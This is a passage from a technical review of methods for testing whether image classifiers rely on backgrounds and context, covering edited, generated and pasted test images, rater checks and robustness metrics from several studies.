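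Later work also uses the gap. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports a gap of 2.4 points for a transformer that finds the object's region on its own and masks out the rest of the image. In the same study, transformers with advanced pre-training, such as DINOv2, had larger gaps than standard networks trained only on ImageNet with modern methods.

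The background gap covers everything behind the object, so it can't show whether the classifier relied on grass or sky. But the same idea would work for a single concept. One could give the lawn under a croquet ball the texture of a lawn from another croquet photograph, then the texture of the ground in a photograph from a random class, and compare the classifier's accuracy in the two cases.

### Controls in the 2021 study

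Santurkar and colleagues used only one of these controls, which was to use several images per style. Their bootstrap intervals are relevant to the fourth premise. They removed overlapping concepts elsewhere, but not in the sensitivity analysis. They describe no equal-area control, no restyling of a concept to look like itself and no same-class surfaces, although one of them, Aleksander Mądry, had also worked on ImageNet-9.

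Some of their comparisons partly address this problem. Collies stand on the same kind of grass as croquet balls, and restyling that grass didn't lower the VGG16's accuracy on them, so editing marks don't always cause errors. But a collie is large and easy to recognise, and the marks might matter more for a small ball. The difference between the two networks' results on the three-toed sloth is better evidence. Both were tested on the same edited pictures, so editing marks could explain the difference only if the ResNet-50 were much more sensitive to them than the VGG16.

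The 25-point drop for croquet balls is an average over many styles. Snow might point to "ski", but wood, graffiti and fur are unlikely to all point to other classes strongly enough to produce a drop that large. Reliance on grass is the most plausible explanation for at least part of the drop, but we can't tell how much without the grass-to-grass control.

In the same study, Santurkar and colleagues also edited a network instead of a picture. They took one photograph of a police van, replaced its road with snow, and used model editing to make the VGG16 respond to snow more like it responds to road. The edited network made fewer errors on the real photographs of vehicles on snowy roads, while ordinary retraining on the same example didn't help. The real photographs were the same before and after the edit, so flat winter light or an unusual bus can't explain the improvement. The network's response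 to snow was therefore probably one cause of the original errors. But the edit replaces the response to snow with the response to road, so it removes a possibly misleading cue and restores a helpful one at the same time.

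## Realistic edits that leave the right answer unchanged

People have to judge whether an edit leaves the right label unchanged, since a program that could do so reliably would be a better classifier than the one under test. One way is to show raters the edited picture without the original, because someone who has just seen a poodle will recognise it under a floral pattern. The raters then pick a label from a short list that includes the classifier's most likely mistakes. Raters also mislabel some unedited photographs, so their accuracy on the edited pictures should be compared with their accuracy on the originals.

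Edits that make a picture's original label wrong inflate the accuracy drop. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the classifier is right on a share a of the originals, and the edit makes the label wrong in a share q of them. If the classifier was as accurate on those pictures as on the rest before the edit, and gets them all wrong afterwards, they add a × q to the drop. With a = 0.80 and q = 0.05, that is 4 percentage points.

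An edited picture can be realistic because it looks like a photograph or because it shows something that happens. A picture of a furry road could have perfect light and no visible seams, but no driver will ever see such a road. To test whether edited pictures look like photographs, one can mix them with an equal number of real ones and ask raters to sort them. If the raters are right about half the time, they can't tell the edits from real photographs. To judge whether the scene occurs, raters need to know where the classifier will be used.

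Making an edit more realistic can make it harder to preserve the label. Repainting only the road to look like winter leaves every pixel of a school bus unchanged, so the label is safe, but the bus still has a clean roof and summer light. A convincing winter scene would put snow on the roof, flatten the light and perhaps bury the wheels. Each of these changes makes the picture more realistic but removes something that helps identify the bus.

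The strength of an edit creates a similar problem, because a faint edit tests very little and a strong one may leave nothing to recognise. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how people respond as edits get stronger. They generated pictures of 90 objects, some familiar, some hybrids (such as a boar crossed with a toaster) and some entirely invented. They then changed each picture in up to twenty steps, with most kinds of change building on the step before. Thirty people saw originals next to changed versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether both could have the same made-up name.

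By the tenth step, edits that removed parts or deformed the shape had brought average ratings below 3. Changes of texture, colour or background lowered ratings less. That is mildly encouraging for restyling, which keeps outlines, but a made-up name can cover more variation than an ImageNet class. People may use one name for two dogs with different coats, whereas ImageNet gives them different labels. By the last step, people rated invented objects about two points lower than familiar ones, so the labels of familiar classes may still hold after stronger edits.

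The same experiment gives reason not to replace the human raters with software. Where people's ratings for changes of shape fell below 3, most of the vision-language models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. One of them, Qwen2-VL, also rated 1,000 pairs of entirely different objects, and for 30% of the pairs its ratings indicated that both objects could have the same name. Tür and colleagues checked 100 of the more complex edits by hand and found 18% noisy or otherwise unusable, even though an automated quality check had already screened the images.

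### Painted snow and real snow

Even if raters accept a painted snowy road, a network might respond to it quite differently from a real one. The police-van experiment by Santurkar and colleagues tests this indirectly. Rewriting a VGG16 using painted snow reduced its errors on real snow.

The method, which they adapted from one for image generators, treats a layer of the network as a lookup table. The activity entering the layer at each position in the picture is a key, and the activity leaving it is the value stored under that key. In the police-van picture with painted snow, the activity entering the layer at the road is the snow key k\*. In the original photograph, the activity leaving the layer at the same positions is v\*, the network's usual response to asphalt. The method then looks for new weights W′ that make the snow key produce the asphalt value, by minimising

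Σ ‖v\* − f(k\*; W′)‖, with W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ,

where f is the layer's operation, W its old weights, d the main direction of the snow keys, C a summary of how keys vary in general, and Λ the vector that the optimisation adjusts. The added term responds only to the part of an input that lies along C⁻¹d, so inputs unlike snow should pass through almost as before. In the snow experiment, the sum ran over the whole picture, which also held the layer to its old output away from the road.

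The real photographs came from Flickr, with about twenty for each class except traffic light, which had only nine. Errors decreased in several of these classes, even though the picture used for the rewrite came from a different class.

This is decent evidence that painted and real snow produce related activity inside the network. The rewrite used no real snowy road, so if the activity were unrelated, changing the network's response to painted snow should not have improved its response to real snow.

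However, a road is itself evidence for a vehicle, and every test picture showed a vehicle or something else found on roads. A rewrite that made the network respond to all sorts of surfaces as if they were road would also have reduced the errors. Repeating the experiment with painted wood instead of painted snow would test this. If results on the real snow photographs improved just as much, the improvement would not be due to the resemblance between painted and real snow.

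A check on other snowy pictures partly answers this objection. On the 246 ImageNet test pictures that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three pictures. If the network now treated all snow as road, it would probably have lost more, since objects such as skis are rarely found on roads. Three new errors are too few to show that the rewrite did harm, but an approximate 95% interval still allows for new errors on about 3.5% of such pictures. Santurkar and colleagues advise against this rewrite if a dataset has classes that can't be recognised without snow.

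There are too few photographs to say much about individual classes, since each one counts for about 5 percentage points of its class's accuracy, or 11 for traffic lights. The experiment also covers only one network and one kind of surface. Most importantly for the sensitivity charts, it doesn't show that the classes that lose the most accuracy on painted snow also lose the most on real snow. Testing that would take real photographs of many classes, both with and without snow.

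The larger tests in the same study used only pictures altered by a single style-transfer network. A rewrite based on three example pictures from one class reduced errors in other classes, often by more than 20 percentage points. It still helped when the test pictures took the same style from a different image, so the classifier seems to treat different wooden textures, for example, as related. But the rewrite may have partly corrected the classifier's response to artifacts of the style-transfer network.

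### Generating new pictures of a class

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion can avoid the summer light by generating a whole winter scene from a sentence, including the snow on the roof. However, the object it generates may not be the kind the classifier was trained on.

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the results. The classifier failed mainly because of a change the prompt hadn't requested. Almost all the generated plates were empty, while ImageNet's plates usually have food on them. With plates that matched ImageNet's, accuracy fell from 90% to 75% when the setting changed to grass. With empty plates and no grass, accuracy was 6%. The team then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and on grass, and the classifier's answers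 again pointed to the missing food.

To get matching plates, Vendrow and colleagues used textual inversion. A text-to-image model turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers. Textual inversion leaves the model unchanged and searches for one new list, which acts as a new word, so that prompts containing it make the model draw pictures like a given set of examples. They learned one such word for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from its training pictures. The prompt then becomes "a photo of a S\* in the grass", where S\* is the learned word. This word can capture details that the class name leaves out, such as the columns that arch bridges usually have.

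The generator still makes mistakes, so a filter based on CLIP removes pictures that score too low for either the class or the requested change. The class cut-off is the score that 80% of real ImageNet photographs of that class exceed. The filter kept 92.6% of pictures with no requested change, 80.3% of those in grass and 60.1% of those in water.

To check the pictures, five crowd workers viewed each grid of 48 and marked those that showed a given class or a given change. They marked generated pictures more often than search-engine results for both the class and the change, and filtering raised the rates further. Pictures retrieved from a huge web collection showed the requested change about as often as the generated ones, but more of them lacked the object.

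The filter may also discard some of the most informative pictures. If a picture of a plate in water is hard for CLIP to recognise, it is probably hard for other classifiers too, and removing it makes them look more robust. Vendrow and colleagues also left out any class with fewer than five surviving pictures for a given change, so the hardest combinations can disappear entirely.

They used the method to compare many ImageNet classifiers on 23 kinds of change. For each kind, they plotted every classifier's accuracy on changed pictures against its accuracy on ordinary generated ones and fitted a line. A steeper line means that better classifiers keep more of their advantage when the pictures change. Placing objects in water reduced accuracy about as much on average as showing them in studio lighting, but the line for water was steeper. Lines were generally steeper for new backgrounds than for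 new lighting.

Because the plate on the table and the plate on the grass are different plates, this approach can't compare each picture with its own edited version. It therefore needs many more pictures to reach the same precision.

### Editing a photograph through its caption

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) returns to editing existing test photographs, but guides the edits with words instead of masks and style images. One program writes a caption for the photograph, such as "a hockey puck sitting on top of a wooden table". A language model, which the team trained on about 600 examples from GPT-3.5, then changes one part of the caption: the subject, an adjective, another object, the background or the medium (from photograph to sculpture, for example). LANCE drops any change too close in meaning to the class name, to guard against editing the object itself.

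The method then edits the picture to match the new caption. It works out the noise from which Stable Diffusion would reproduce the original photograph, and runs the model again from that noise with the new caption. For part of the run, it copies the original's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to one another, to help preserve the layout. Small edits can copy these maps for most of the run, but a new background needs much less copying, so the strongest edits also keep the least of the photograph. The method uses CLIP scores to help choose how long to copy the maps for each picture and to remove edits that went wrong.

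Prabhu and colleagues tested four classifiers on 15 ImageNet classes for which networks are known to rely on context. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.42 | 56.25 |
| Reconstructed, same caption | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.24 | 55.90 |
| One random word replaced | 78.81 | 81.91 | 85.79 | 50.13 |
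| One chosen part changed | 74.01 | 79.00 | 81.18 | 48.27 |

The reconstructions are a control, much like restyling a lawn as another lawn. Classifiers lose almost no accuracy on them, so passing a photograph through the diffusion model does little harm in itself. But this control can't reveal damage that appears only when the caption changes.

Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited pictures. On average, they scored the pictures 4.2 out of 5 for realism, 4.5 for changing only what the edit required, and 3.7 for carrying out the edit. They found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases.

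The drops are small enough that the remaining 5% could explain much of the drop for some classifiers. If the classifiers missed all of those pictures, and the pictures had been as easy as the rest before editing, lost labels would account for 4.0 of the ResNet's 5.8 points and 4.3 of the vision transformer's 6.4. They could explain ConvNeXt's entire drop of 4.2 points, but only 2.8 of CLIP's 8.0. This is close to a worst case, because raters might have rejected some of the original photographs' labels too. The 5% is also quite uncertain, because it comes from only fifty pictures.

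Background changes affected the classifiers' confidence most. They also received the lowest rating for how well the edit was carried out, 3.3, because the program sometimes altered the wrong region. Some of the apparent sensitivity to backgrounds may therefore come from changes elsewhere in the picture.

Some of the captions were faulty. One described a purple howler monkey, and another replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a picture whose class was "space bar", which removed the space bar. The generator also made changes that weren't in the captions. Turning a woman into a lifeguard also changed her apparent gender and made her muscular, and turning people into athletes changed their apparent race. Prabhu and colleagues inspected all 781 edited pictures and removed eight more for reasons like these. The measurement problem is similar to the one with the empty plates, since anything the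 generator associates with the new word can also appear in the picture.

Still, the method found a dependence that a list of surfaces would not have suggested. A ResNet-50 recognised "dog sled" when huskies pulled the sled, but not after the edit replaced them with schnauzers. The correct label stays the same, because a sled pulled by schnauzers is still a dog sled. This test would have been hard to make by restyling, which keeps a dog's outline and can only change its coat.

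### Requirements in place of labels

Whether an edit preserves the label depends on what the label covers, which is debatable for a class like "groom". *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this debate by writing a requirement as a condition and a required response. For example, one requirement for a driving model is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres in front, in the same lane, the car must not accelerate. An edit is acceptable as long as the condition remains true, so it can change anything the condition doesn't mention, such as the colour of the vehicle or the trees by the road.

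The user arranges these features in a hierarchy. Under "vehicle in front" are type and colour, and under colour are black, green, blue and a space for colours nobody has listed. Testing then proceeds in rounds:

1. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, changes one broad feature, with instructions to leave the rest of the scene alone.
2. The model under test runs on the edited pictures, and the program collects those on which it violates the requirement.
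3. A vision-language model compares each of these pictures with its original and describes the differences in words.
4. The program groups descriptions that mean the same thing. The largest groups become the features to edit in the next round.

In one case the search moved from vehicles in general to colour, and then to green, blue and teal. Teal was not in the hierarchy the user had supplied.

Mozumder and colleagues applied this to a driving network trained in a simulator, an object detector on a NASA test rover, and a model that finds large rocks in pictures of Mars. None of these is an ImageNet-style classifier. For each requirement, they started from 100 pictures that the model handled correctly and made ten edited versions per feature.

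On average, 93.4% of the edited pictures still satisfied the condition. The rate was 99.7% for Mars, 95.5% for the rover and 91.3% for driving. Small classifiers made this check for the driving and rover pictures, and a vision-language model made it for the Mars pictures by answering a yes-or-no question.

The driving classifiers were only 94.5% accurate on average, so even perfect edits would not have scored 100%. If the classifiers had equal false positive and false negative rates and worked as well on edited pictures as on others, a measured 91.3% would correspond to a true rate of about 96%. The lowest figure, 71.4%, was for changes in the density of trees when the condition included a green traffic light. Mozumder and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that the condition still held and the classifier was wrong, because the light was sometimes hard to see even in the original.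 Ratings from people on a random sample would be better evidence than this inspection.

Overall, 16.3% of the tests ended in failure. For the requirement not to accelerate, failures occurred in 39.7% of tests when the vehicle in front was made green, 11.3% when it was made blue and 10.5% when it was changed to a truck. Among the Mars weather edits, only dust storms caused any failures, in 2.4% of tests. The model handled every starting picture correctly, so no edit could correct a wrong answer. Some of these failures may be borderline cases in which any small change would have caused a failure.

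Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify the model's weaknesses, but their figures don't clearly support this. A green truck caused failures in 25.5% of tests, fewer than green alone. For the requirement that a car in the leftmost lane should not steer left, new lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests, an altered traffic-light pole in 26.7% and both together in 51.3%. If the two changes caused failures independently, about 48% of tests would fail, so amplification would account for only about 3 percentage points.

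In tests of the same requirement, changing the whole background left only 9.7% passing. The driving network learned from simulator images, and a new background may look unlike any of them. A reconstruction control like the one in LANCE would help show how much of the failure comes from redrawing the image.

### What words gained and what they lost

Text-driven editing doesn't require a segmentation model that can recognise the concept, or a picture of the new surface. A tester can ask for a different breed, a dust storm or an unlit street, and a language model can suggest changes that the tester hadn't thought of. The results usually look better, too. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their diffusion edits of street photographs with an older set made by applying style-transfer networks to the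 whole picture. Measured by CLIP, all of their snowy streets matched a description of snow better than the original description, compared with 16.3% of the older ones. This comparison favours their method because the method already uses CLIP scores to discard weak edits. For night scenes, the older set was closer to real photographs on a standard measure of distance.

Editing with text gives less control over the rest of the picture than masked style transfer, which by construction leaves the pixels outside the mask unchanged. With text, only the wording limits where the editor makes changes. Yin and colleagues call the unintended changes "edits leakage", and their examples include objects that vanish from the background and details that shift around a recoloured object. Leakage matters especially for the segmentation models they tested, which have to label every pixel, but it can mislead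 a test of a classifier just as easily. If recolouring a car also blurs the road sign behind it, an error may not be due to the car's colour.

Their remedy is to use a mask again. A diffusion model works on a compressed version of the picture, and at each step of the edit they reset everything outside the mask to its original values. This is the same operation that puts a snowy road back under an unchanged bus, but applied to compressed values instead of pixels. Converting those values back into a picture introduces errors. Reconstruction with no edit lowered the average score of 13 segmentation models from 84.43 to 83.19 on one dataset, so Yin and colleagues measure drops in score relative to the reconstructed pictures.

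They also discard regions where a separate segmentation model does much better or much worse than usual, because they assume the edit went wrong there. An unusually large error could just as well be a real model failure, so they set the threshold loosely to avoid removing too many of those.

Mask guidance is used only for edits to a single object. Weather edits change the whole picture, so that snow can affect the light and the objects in the scene. If a classifier then mislabels a snowy picture of a bus, the error may come from changes to the road, the sky or the bus itself.

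## Graded snow and graffiti, and how newer models compare

A winter photograph of a school bus can show a little snow on the verge or a drift up to the windows. An edit that adds a fixed amount of snow tests only one point in that range, so it can't show how much snow it takes to make a classifier fail.

Suppose two classifiers correctly label ten pictures of school buses, and we then make the snow in those pictures heavier in five steps. The table shows how many wrong answers each classifier gives. AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, is the reference.

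| Severity of snow | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Classifier B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| AlexNet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

A and B each make ten errors on the fifty snowy pictures, an average drop of 20 points. But A is 20 points behind in the lightest snow and 60 points ahead in the heaviest. A yes-or-no test would favour whichever classifier did better in the amount of snow the tester chose.

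The failure point of a picture is the lowest severity at which the classifier gets it wrong. With x_s for the picture at severity s and k for the right class, it is

s\* = min{s : f(x_s) ≠ k}.

If a picture stays misclassified once a classifier gets it wrong, classifier A has a failure point of 0.5 on two pictures and never fails on the other eight. Classifier B has a failure point of 2.0 on two pictures and 2.5 on six, and never fails on the last two. A histogram of the failure points shows this difference, but the average does not.

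Relative corruption error, a measure that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C, does the opposite and condenses all severities into one number. With E_s for the share of wrong answers at severity s, it is

rCE = Σ_s (E_s − E_0) / Σ_s (E_s^AlexNet − E_0^AlexNet).

Both classifiers score 1.0/2.5 = 0.40, so they lose 40% as much accuracy as AlexNet. A lower score is better. Because the formula subtracts the errors made at severity 0, a classifier that is mediocre at every severity can still get a good score.

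### A dial for snow

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to more than 40 classifiers. They generated all the pictures with Stable Diffusion, using Vendrow and colleagues' learned class words to make the objects resemble ImageNet's.

The severity dial is an adapter, a small set of extra weights Δ that they add to the generator's own weights θ:

θ′ = θ + s · Δ.

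Training adjusts Δ so that the generator responds to the prompt "school bus" as it would to "school bus in heavy snow". At s = 0 the generator is unchanged, and raising s strengthens the effect. The team trained a separate adapter for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, 1,400 in all, because snow settles differently on a bus than on a husky. Six shifts are weather conditions: heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. The other eight are styles: cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo.

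Each sequence has six pictures, at severities from 0 to 2.5, all generated from the same random noise. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the layout takes shape. The result is roughly the same bus in the same place, with more and more snow.

All of these shifts change the whole image, including the object, so they are not concept-level transformations. Heavy snow lands on the bus as well as the road, and the graffiti style redraws the entire scene as graffiti instead of covering one signboard. A graded concept-level edit would need only the mask m and the restyled picture S(x, s) from the 2021 method, with a strength α between 0 and 1:

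x′ = x + α · m · (S(x, s) − x).

The severity steps are not quite even. According to a CLIP score, raising the severity by 0.5 strengthened the shift in 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of pictures at severity 1.0, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2.0 and 84% at 2.5. A picture with a failure point of 1.0 may therefore have no snow that anyone would notice. Other graded edits have similar problems. The artistic-style edits that Tür and colleagues used stopped getting stronger after about 16 of 20 steps. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses ordered picture sequences such as a samosa going from triangular to round, reports that diffusion editors often left visible artefacts or changed the identity of the object.

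### Pictures that no longer show the class

A strong adapter can bury the bus completely or turn it into something else. To build a filter for such pictures, Dünkel and colleagues collected a labelled set of snow and cartoon pictures. They accepted the easy ones automatically and had two people judge each of the 2,700 hard ones.

The new filter makes four checks, going beyond the CLIP check that Vendrow and colleagues used. Two compare the picture with text, one using the class name alone and the other using the class name plus the shift. The other two compare it with the unshifted picture from the same sequence, using image features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled pictures. The filter removes a picture if it fails two of the four checks.

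| | CLIP filter | Four checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bad pictures removed | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Good pictures removed (false positives) | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Both filters remove nearly all the bad pictures, but the CLIP filter also removes more than a third of the good ones. The good pictures it removes tend to be hard to classify, so a ResNet-50 looks more robust on the rest. With the four checks, the ResNet-50's losses are close to its losses on the pictures that people approved.

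The finished benchmark contains 192,168 of the 420,000 pictures generated, with 32,028 at each severity. People checked 300 pictures from the benchmark and found three that didn't show their class. This 1% error rate matters little at severity 2.5, where many networks lose 10 to 19 points, but it could explain much of the drop at severity 1.0, where most lose only one or two.

The team used a sequence only if all its pictures were valid. If a bus disappears in the heaviest snow, this rule also excludes its pictures with lighter snow, leaving the buses that snow hides least.

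Real weather seems to be harder for classifiers than generated weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ten broad categories from OOD-CV, a set of real photographs, and generated pictures of the same categories in snow, fog and rain. The network classified about 95% of the generated pictures correctly up to severity 1.5 and lost accuracy from 2.0 on, but even at 3.0 it did better than on the real photographs. It scored 70.3% on 273 real photographs with snow. The researchers attribute the gap to other difficulties in the real photographs, such as poor quality and partly hidden objects. That is plausible, but the gap could also arise because the generated snow is too easy.

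### How training changes the result

The networks in the next table have similar numbers of weights and learned from the same ImageNet pictures.

| Network | Kind | rCE |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba | State-space model, which scans the patches in sequence and carries a running summary along | 0.574 |
| DeiT3 | Vision transformer with a modern training recipe | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt | Modern convolutional network | 0.686 |
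| ResNet-152 | Older convolutional design | 0.790 |
| ViT | Vision transformer with a basic training recipe | 0.926 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a difference of 0.036 between one VMamba and one DeiT3. The gap between the two vision transformers, DeiT3 and ViT, is much more striking. They share a basic design and differ mainly in training, yet the gap between them is larger than the one between VMamba and ResNet-152. As in the shuffling tests by Burgert and colleagues, training seems to matter at least as much as architecture.

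The score can also make a small difference look large. Averaged over all 14 shifts, DeiT3's accuracy falls from 91% to 79% between severity 0 and 2.5, and ConvNeXt's from 93% to 79%. ConvNeXt gets the worse score because it started higher. When the team corrected for accuracy on unshifted pictures, ConvNeXt scored better than DeiT3.

Larger models generally do better, though not at every step up in size. The five DeiT3 models score 0.747, 0.758, 0.610, 0.574 and 0.582 from smallest to largest. The larger ones are also more accurate on ordinary pictures, and Dünkel and colleagues attribute their advantage to that higher accuracy rather than to the extra weights.

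The team compared kinds of pre-training using the same transformer design, ViT-B/16. Self-supervised methods first train a model on pictures without labels, for example by having it fill in hidden patches, and then train it on labeled pictures.

| Pre-training | rCE |
|---|---|
| None (labelled ImageNet only) | 0.926 |
| Labels, on the larger ImageNet-21k | 0.722 |
| MAE, self-supervised | 0.732 |
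| MoCov3, self-supervised | 0.669 |
| DINOv1, self-supervised | 0.636 |

Two of the three self-supervised networks beat the one that saw many more labelled pictures, and Dünkel and colleagues take this as evidence that self-supervision improves robustness more than extra labelled data does. But that network is a weak baseline, because DeiT3, a similar transformer trained only on labelled ImageNet pictures, beats all three self-supervised networks with a score of 0.610. The DINOv1 figure is also uncertain, since the appendix gives 0.676 for what appears to be the same network. A version in which only the final layer was trained on labels scored 0.851, so the pre-training can't account for the whole gain.

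CLIP has the best scores in the appendix. One CLIP transformer, with no training on ImageNet, scores 0.230, and its accuracy falls only from 87% to 81%. ConvNeXt is ahead of it up to severity 1.5 but behind from 2.0 on. DINOv2 models score between 0.349 and 0.639. CLIP's training pictures must include many cartoons, tattoos and snowstorms, so these shifts are less unusual for it than for a network trained only on ImageNet. But the filter used CLIP and DINOv2 features to keep pictures that still matched the class or the original, which may favour classifiers built on those features.

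Training that CLIP design further on ImageNet raised its score from 0.230 to 0.482, although the model made fewer errors overall. It became more accurate on ordinary pictures but lost more of that accuracy as the shifts got stronger.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested four CLIP and two DINOv2 networks on common changes to a whole picture, such as compression, fog and blur, and found that the networks were generally not robust. A blur that imitates frosted glass cut the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier of this type by 9.4%.

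### Gradual and abrupt failures

Under the painting style, the networks' ranking depends on severity. The basic ViT does better than the others at low severity and worse at high severity. Under the cartoon style, the ranking is the same at every severity. Dünkel and colleagues treat two networks as tied only if their one-standard-error intervals overlap. This is a lenient test for a difference, so chance may explain some of the smaller changes in ranking.

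Failure points in snow are spread over the whole scale, as flakes and drifts gradually cover more of the object, while most of those under the cartoon style fall around severity 1.5. The team suggests this is because ImageNet has a "comic book" class. Many pictures may switch to that label at about the same point, once they look enough like a page from a comic. If so, the cartoon style is a misleading cue, much as snow on the road can lead a classifier to answer "snowplow". Counting how many of the wrong labels at severity 1.5 are "comic book" would test this.

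Some networks fail more abruptly than others. In the painting style, failures increase gradually for DeiT3 but jump at 1.5 for ConvNeXt. The position of that jump is more useful than either network's average for deciding when a system should stop relying on its camera.

### Objects on increasingly unlikely backgrounds

A test of context has to keep the object the same while changing its surroundings. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) changed the surroundings by degrees. Their benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, consists of 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes and 1,137 ImageNet backgrounds, each with its original object removed and the gap filled. They pasted objects onto 260 of the backgrounds at random positions to make 953,862 pictures, and ran 35 models on them.

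They needed a number for how badly an object fits a background. The last layer of a classifier holds one row of weights for each class, and the network computes the score of class k by multiplying row w_k with its summary h of the picture. Classes with similar rows, such as two kinds of bird, respond to similar features. The distance between classes i and j is

D_ij = 1 − cos(w_i, w_j).

Bersch and colleagues put this distance on a common scale across ten ImageNet classifiers and averaged it. For each background, they then ranked all the other classes by their distance from the class the background came from, nearest first. If the background came from a bird photograph, other birds should come early in the ranking and household appliances late.

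All 35 models were less accurate on the 25 farthest classes than on the 25 nearest, by about 9 to 19 points and 14.5 on average. Older convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP all followed much the same curve.

Pasting always leaves marks, so the team checked whether objects at greater distances were smaller, nearer the edge or more crudely cut out. None of the 18 properties they measured had a correlation above 0.027 with the ranking. The choice of cut-outs mattered more. Correcting for the general difficulty of each cut-out and background, and for position and size, reduced the average decline from 14.5 to 9.9 points. Sharp edges around the object made almost no further difference. About 10 points is therefore a better estimate of the decline caused by the mismatch itself.

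Six representative models, shown only the background, identified the missing object's class in 13.3% of pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, compared with 2.9% if the labels were shuffled. Accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower with the object on plain black, plain white or noise than on the original photographs.

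For one design, ViT-B/16, Bersch and colleagues also checked which class each patch of the picture pointed to. Sometimes many patches pointed to the right object but the network's overall answer was wrong. In 98.7% of these cases, the right class was among the network's top five answers. A rule that swaps the top two answers when a compact cluster of patches supports the runner-up corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. The team chose the rule's settings on the same pictures, so its gain of 5.7 points is probably optimistic. Still, the result suggests that some context errors happen after the network has found the object.

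### Backgrounds where the trend reverses

The decline is an average over 260 backgrounds. For each one, the team computed the correlation between distance and accuracy. The correlation was −0.5 or lower for 129 backgrounds and between −0.5 and 0 for another 55. It was positive for the remaining 76, where accuracy tended to rise as objects fit the background less, and it was above 0.5 for 25 of those. The strong declines came mostly from nature scenes, while the reversals came more often from scenes with human-made surroundings.

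Bersch and colleagues suggest that a forest or a sea creates stronger expectations than a table or a yard, where almost anything could turn up. That would explain a weak trend better than a reversed one. The objects themselves may also differ. The classes closest to a table background are probably household things, with animals far away, and the reverse is probably true for a forest. If networks recognise a cut-out animal more easily than a cut-out ladle, accuracy will rise with distance on the table and fall with distance in the forest, regardless of the background's own effect. The correction for cut-outs removed about a third of the average decline, which fits this idea, but the team's figures for single backgrounds don't include that correction.

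### What counts as distant

The steady decline also depends on how one defines distance. When the team used distances from DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE, after training a new final layer for each on ImageNet labels, accuracy fell by 8.1, 10.2 and 12.5 points, respectively. But when they used the same DINOv2 network to measure how similar photographs of two classes look, accuracy fell at first, then rose, and ended 2.2 points above where it started. Accuracy also didn't decline steadily when they used distances between class names in CLIP's text network, or steps in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning.

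There may be a simple reason for this. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, a 2026 paper on CLIP and its successor SigLIP 2, finds that these networks represent a picture roughly as the sum of a part for the object and a part for the background. Suppose the same holds for ordinary classifiers, and that the background's part points along the row of the class it came from, with strength a. For rows of length one, the background then adds

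a · cos(w_object, w_background) = a · (1 − D)

to the score of the object's class. The larger D is, the less the background helps. A distance that comes from the classifiers' own last layers is thus very well suited to predicting their errors, while a person's idea of what belongs together might predict them less well. Bersch and colleagues didn't compare their distances with human judgments.

In a test for circularity, the 27 models that were not used to define the distance declined by 14.2 points on average, compared with 15.4 for the eight that were. The pattern is therefore common to many networks and not specific to the ten that supplied the distances.

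### Whether newer models rely less on context

The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results for newer models. Modern training and large pre-training sets clearly reduced the accuracy lost to graded snow and styles, but every model, including CLIP, lost accuracy on mismatched backgrounds.

However, they measure different things. In a snowy or cartoon version of a bus scene, the bus is still on a road and all parts of the picture match. A model can get better at such pictures by handling unfamiliar textures better, even if it relies on the road as much as before. In ImageNet-OOC1k, the textures are unchanged but the object doesn't match its surroundings.

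If newer models rely less on context, their decline with distance should be smaller. The average decline was 13.3 points for the 21 models from DeiT, BEiT (another family of vision transformers), ConvNeXt, Inception and CLIP, and 17.2 points for the six additional ResNets and EfficientNets. The difference is modest, and the two groups don't divide new models from old ones, because the first includes Inception, an old design. The distances also came partly from ResNets and EfficientNets, so they may fit those families better.

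Results on pictures without the object suggest the opposite. BEiT and ConvNeXt models were the best at naming the missing object from its background, while CLIP and the older convolutional networks were worse. Newer classifiers have apparently learned more about which things occur where. They may not use this knowledge when the object is visible, but these results give no reason to think that better training has taught them to ignore the background.

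### Vision-language models in 2026

No study from 2026 appears to have restyled a single concept, such as the road or the signboard, and tested current vision-language models on the result. *Concept Regions Matter*, a CLIP benchmark from 2025, comes fairly close. It places 33 ImageNet classes on generated backgrounds that include snow, forest and desert, but it replaces the whole background. Three studies from 2026 test related questions.

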